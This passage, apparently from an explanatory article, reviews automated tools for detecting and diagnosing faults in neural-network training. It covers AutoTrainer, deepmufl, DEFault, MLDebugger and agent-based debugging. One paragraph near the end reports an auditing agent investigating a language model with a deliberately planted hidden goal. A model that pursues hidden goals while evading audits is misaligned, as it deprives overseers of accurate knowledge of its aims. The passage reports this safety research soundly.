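- **Oscillating loss.** The loss keeps rising and falling without a downward trend.
- **Slow convergence.** The loss falls so slowly that accuracy stays low.

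When AutoTrainer detects one of these, it applies a standard remedy and starts training again. For an oscillating loss, it can change the starting weights, increase the batch size, lower the learning rate or replace the optimizer. If the problem returns, it tries the next remedy. If a different problem appears, it treats the old one as solved and moves on to the new one.

Automatic monitoring is useful because the problems do not occur in every run, so a developer who trains a network only once might see no sign of them. The researchers trained one network 100 times with the same program and data. ReLU neurons died in 80 of the runs, which had an average accuracy of 11%, compared with 85% for the other 20.

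Across 495 models, AutoTrainer detected all 316 problems with no false alarms and repaired 309 of them. Average test accuracy rose from 32% to 80%. *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training* reports a later version that covers eight types of problem and fixed 98% of the problems it detected in 701 models.

But AutoTrainer did much worse in a later comparison on 52 faulty programs, detecting a fault in only about a fifth of them. Its perfect detection in the first test was limited to the five problems, while the later test also included faults that cause none of them. A successful repair can also leave the cause unidentified. If badly scaled data made the loss oscillate, a lower learning rate might stop the oscillation, and the developer might never look at the data.

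### Changing a network to find the faulty layer

A second approach is to make small changes, called mutations, to a trained network and observe which ones affect its mistakes. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) presents deepmufl, which uses 79 kinds of mutation, such as halving a neuron's weights, deleting a layer or replacing an activation function. It does not retrain the network after a mutation.

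The researchers illustrate this with an invented engineer whose two-layer network predicts whether a mold will produce a proper triangle. The network gets two of six test cases right. deepmufl mutates each layer and records which answers change. In its simplest scoring method, a mutation's score is the share of changed answers that were originally wrong. The table shows four of the 12 mutations.

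| Mutation | Wrong answers that changed | Right answers that changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation function in layer 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Halve a neuron's weights in layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Halve a neuron's bias (the constant added to its sum) in layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replace the activation function in layer 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each layer's score is the highest score among its mutations, so layer 2 scores 1 and layer 1 scores 0. The engineer sees layer 2 at the top of the list, with its highest-scoring mutation. She replaces ReLU in that layer with softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. After retraining, the network gets four of the six cases right.

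Ghanbari and colleagues tested five scoring methods on 109 bugs from Stack Overflow. The best one raises a mutation's score for correcting wrong answers, lowers it for spoiling right ones, and averages the scores for each layer. It ranked a faulty layer first for 53 of the bugs.

| Kind of bug | Bugs | Faulty layer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 80 | 41 |
| Properties of a layer, such as its number of neurons | 17 | 6 |
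| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 8 | 3 |
| Type or properties of the whole model | 4 | 3 |
| All | 109 | 53 |

The best of four other tools found 30 of these bugs, and DeepLocalize found 26. deepmufl found 21 that the others all missed, including the ReLU fault that prevented negative outputs. An engineer using all the tools together could have found 87, so the tools are most useful in combination.

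Ghanbari and colleagues do not compare deepmufl's rankings with random ones. In a two-layer network like the one in the example, a random ranking would put the faulty layer first half the time. The comparison with other tools suggests that deepmufl helps locate faults, but the result of 53 out of 109 is harder to interpret without knowing how many layers each network had.

deepmufl also works only on a finished network, which no longer contains the learning rate or the training data. It therefore cannot identify a fault in either, and the researchers left such faults out of their test. Training and diagnosis together took an average of 37 minutes. Testing a random half of the mutations cut the diagnosis itself from 17 minutes to 9 and still found 49 of the 53 bugs.

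A newer technique saves time without skipping any mutations. If a mutation affects only the eighth layer, the first seven produce the same values as before, so a program can calculate those values once and reuse them. In *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) used this to cut the time mutation testing takes by an average of 45% on 15 networks, and proved that the results stay the same. Their experiments measured how well test data expose mutations, not how well a tool locates bugs, but they say other uses of mutation could benefit too.

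### Learning from thousands of faulty programs

Researchers can train a classifier to recognise faulty programs instead of writing rules. The classifier needs many labelled examples, but few real ones are available. In *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) repaired 60 programs from Stack Overflow, then planted faults in them to produce 14,652 variants. They ran each variant repeatedly to average out chance differences and labelled it faulty if its accuracy was significantly worse than the original's. This gave them 9,855 faulty programs and 4,797 correct ones.

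Their tool, DEFault, records 23 measurements during training, including trends in the loss, the size of the gradients and the use of memory. It then works in three stages:

1. A classifier decides whether the program is faulty.
2. If so, seven more classifiers look for faults in the hyperparameters, loss, activation function, layers, optimizer, weights and regularization (methods that limit overfitting). A program can have several faults.
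3. For a hyperparameter fault, further classifiers choose among the learning rate, batch size, lack of batching and number of passes through the data. For a layer fault, DEFault uses SHAP scores to rank features of the network's design, such as its number of layers of each type.

Jahan and colleagues tested DEFault on variants that they had held back from training and on 52 real faulty programs.

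| Average recall | Held-back variants | Real programs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a program was faulty | 98% | 94% |
| Diagnosing the type of fault | 92% | 63% |

Detection carried over well to the real programs, but diagnosis did not. One possible reason is that all the variants came from only 60 programs, so DEFault may have trained on variants similar to those in its test. Even the 63% is generous, because naming one fault counted as success when a program had several. By that standard, DEFault succeeded with 33 of the 52 programs and DeepFD, the best earlier tool, with 27.

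DEFault's ability to find the exact cause is harder to judge, because only seven of the real programs had layer faults. Its highest-ranked feature was the right one for four of them, and one of its top five was right for six. Someone would still have to work out what to change. In a case study of the image network PixelCNN, for example, DEFault first suggested checking the number and configuration of a certain kind of layer.

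PixelCNN had the wrong loss function, too little training and layers that were too small. DEFault found all three types of fault but also reported a false one in the optimizer. The researchers think the wrong loss function distorted the measurements DEFault uses to judge the optimizer. They could recognise the false alarm because they already knew the faults, but a developer who didn't might have replaced a suitable optimizer.

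False alarms matter more when most programs are correct. DEFault wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct variants in its test set. Suppose a company has 1,000 training programs and 50 are faulty. At the test-set rates, DEFault would detect 49 of the faulty programs and flag about 48 of the correct ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false.

### How real the test faults are

The 52 programs came from the collection built for DeepFD. Jahangirova and colleagues checked how closely that collection and four others matched their sources. They required the faulty code, the correction and the training data to match the original report, and the data to be realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults they analysed met all four conditions. In the DeepFD collection, 2 of 36 faults did.

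One program in the collection came from a developer whose digit classifier was only 10% accurate. The accepted answer on Stack Overflow was that the developer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The collection's version also changes two activation functions and the batch size. A tool that reported a wrong activation function could therefore get credit for finding a fault that wasn't in the developer's original program.

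DeepLocalize's collection has a similar problem with the ReLU fault that prevented negative answers. The developer was predicting the toxicity of chemicals from a file of measurements. The collection replaces that file with a list of target values from the Stack Overflow post, arranged in eight columns, so the network no longer trains on the original inputs.

Jahangirova and colleagues also tried to reproduce 90 of the more realistic faults and succeeded with 49. The results of 34 of 40 and 33 of 52 therefore measure success on the researchers' reconstructions, which may be easier or harder to diagnose than the programs developers wrote.

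### Finding the cause from recorded runs

All these tools examine one program at a time. If an engineer has records of several runs, a tool can instead compare the runs that worked with those that failed. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) presents MLDebugger, which does this using the provenance of each run, such as its dataset, learning method, library version and settings, together with its result.

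MLDebugger fits a decision tree to the recorded runs and looks for a setting, or a combination of settings, that occurs only in failed ones. It then tries new runs that keep the suspected settings and vary the others. If any new run succeeds, MLDebugger rules out those settings as the cause and fits a new tree to all the runs so far. If all the new runs fail, it reports the suspected settings as the cause.

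In the researchers' example, a data scientist has recorded three runs and wants scores of at least 0.6. MLDebugger adds the last four runs in the table.

| Run | Dataset | Learning method | Library version | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iris | Logistic regression | 1.0 | 0.9 | Success |
| 2 | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 | Success |
| 3 | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 | Failure |
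| 4 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 | Failure |
| 5 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 1.0 | 0.7 | Success |
| 6 | Digits | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 0.3 | Failure |
| 7 | Iris | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.1 | Failure |

After the first three runs, the failure could have come from gradient boosting or from version 2.0 of the library, because only run 3 used either. MLDebugger tests gradient boosting first. Run 5 uses it and succeeds, so gradient boosting can't be the sole cause. In the new tree, version 2.0 is the suspected cause, and runs 6 and 7 fail with that version even though they use other learning methods. MLDebugger therefore reports only the library version, the smallest explanation that fits the results.

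A person reading the original three records could not have reached this conclusion, because the necessary runs did not exist yet. Provenance can therefore be used in an automatic search as well as a human one. But the search in the example is incomplete, because the seven runs cover only four of the six combinations of dataset and learning method possible with version 2.0. Lourenço and colleagues define a definitive cause as one for which no combination succeeds, so strictly speaking, the other two should also have been tested.

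Sometimes a failure requires several settings at once. The decision tree may then describe the same cause in more than one way. For example, one path to failure might be version 2.0 with large batches on the Iris data, and another might be version 2.0 with large batches on other data. MLDebugger simplifies these to "version 2.0 and large batches".

The researchers tested MLDebugger on a medical, an insurance and a restaurant-sales dataset from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. They ran every combination of settings and worked out the true causes by hand. MLDebugger made mistakes with very few runs, but with enough runs it always found at least one true cause and reported no false ones. Two older methods, which analyse existing runs but do not propose new ones, found fewer causes or reported some false ones, even when given the runs MLDebugger had chosen.

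The engineer still has to define failure, and the definition can change the diagnosis. On the insurance data, with a minimum accuracy of 40%, MLDebugger identified two learning methods as causes of failure. With a higher minimum, it identified every method except random forest, although the pipeline was the same. The second result shows which method meets a stricter standard, and it would be misleading to call all the others bugs.

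MLDebugger also searches only among the settings and values that someone has recorded. Lourenço and colleagues mention a pipeline that went wrong when its input changed from monthly to weekly data. MLDebugger could identify the new dataset as the cause, but not find a few bad rows inside it. The researchers planned to add a search for faulty parts of a dataset. Each new run takes time, so the method could be too slow for a large neural network that takes weeks to train. *BugDoc* (2020) applies the same approach to computational pipelines in general.

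### AI agents as debuggers

A language-model agent can read code and results and propose a cause that nobody has listed as a setting or written a rule for. Li and colleagues' agent did this for unfamiliar faults in damaged image networks. The researchers had planted those faults, so they could check every diagnosis.

AI companies also use agents to inspect language models for unwanted goals. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic describe an agent that can question a model and examine features of its internal activity. They tested it on a model they knew had a hidden goal. The agent uncovered the goal in no more than about 13% of single investigations, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. An agent's failure to find a problem is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

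When a training program has a real fault, nobody knows the cause in advance, so engineers should test an agent's diagnosis before relying on it. They can make the suggested change and no other, retrain several times from different starting weights, and compare the results with the same number of runs of the original program. One successful run would be weak evidence, because the network with dying ReLU neurons trained normally in 20 of 100 runs without any correction.
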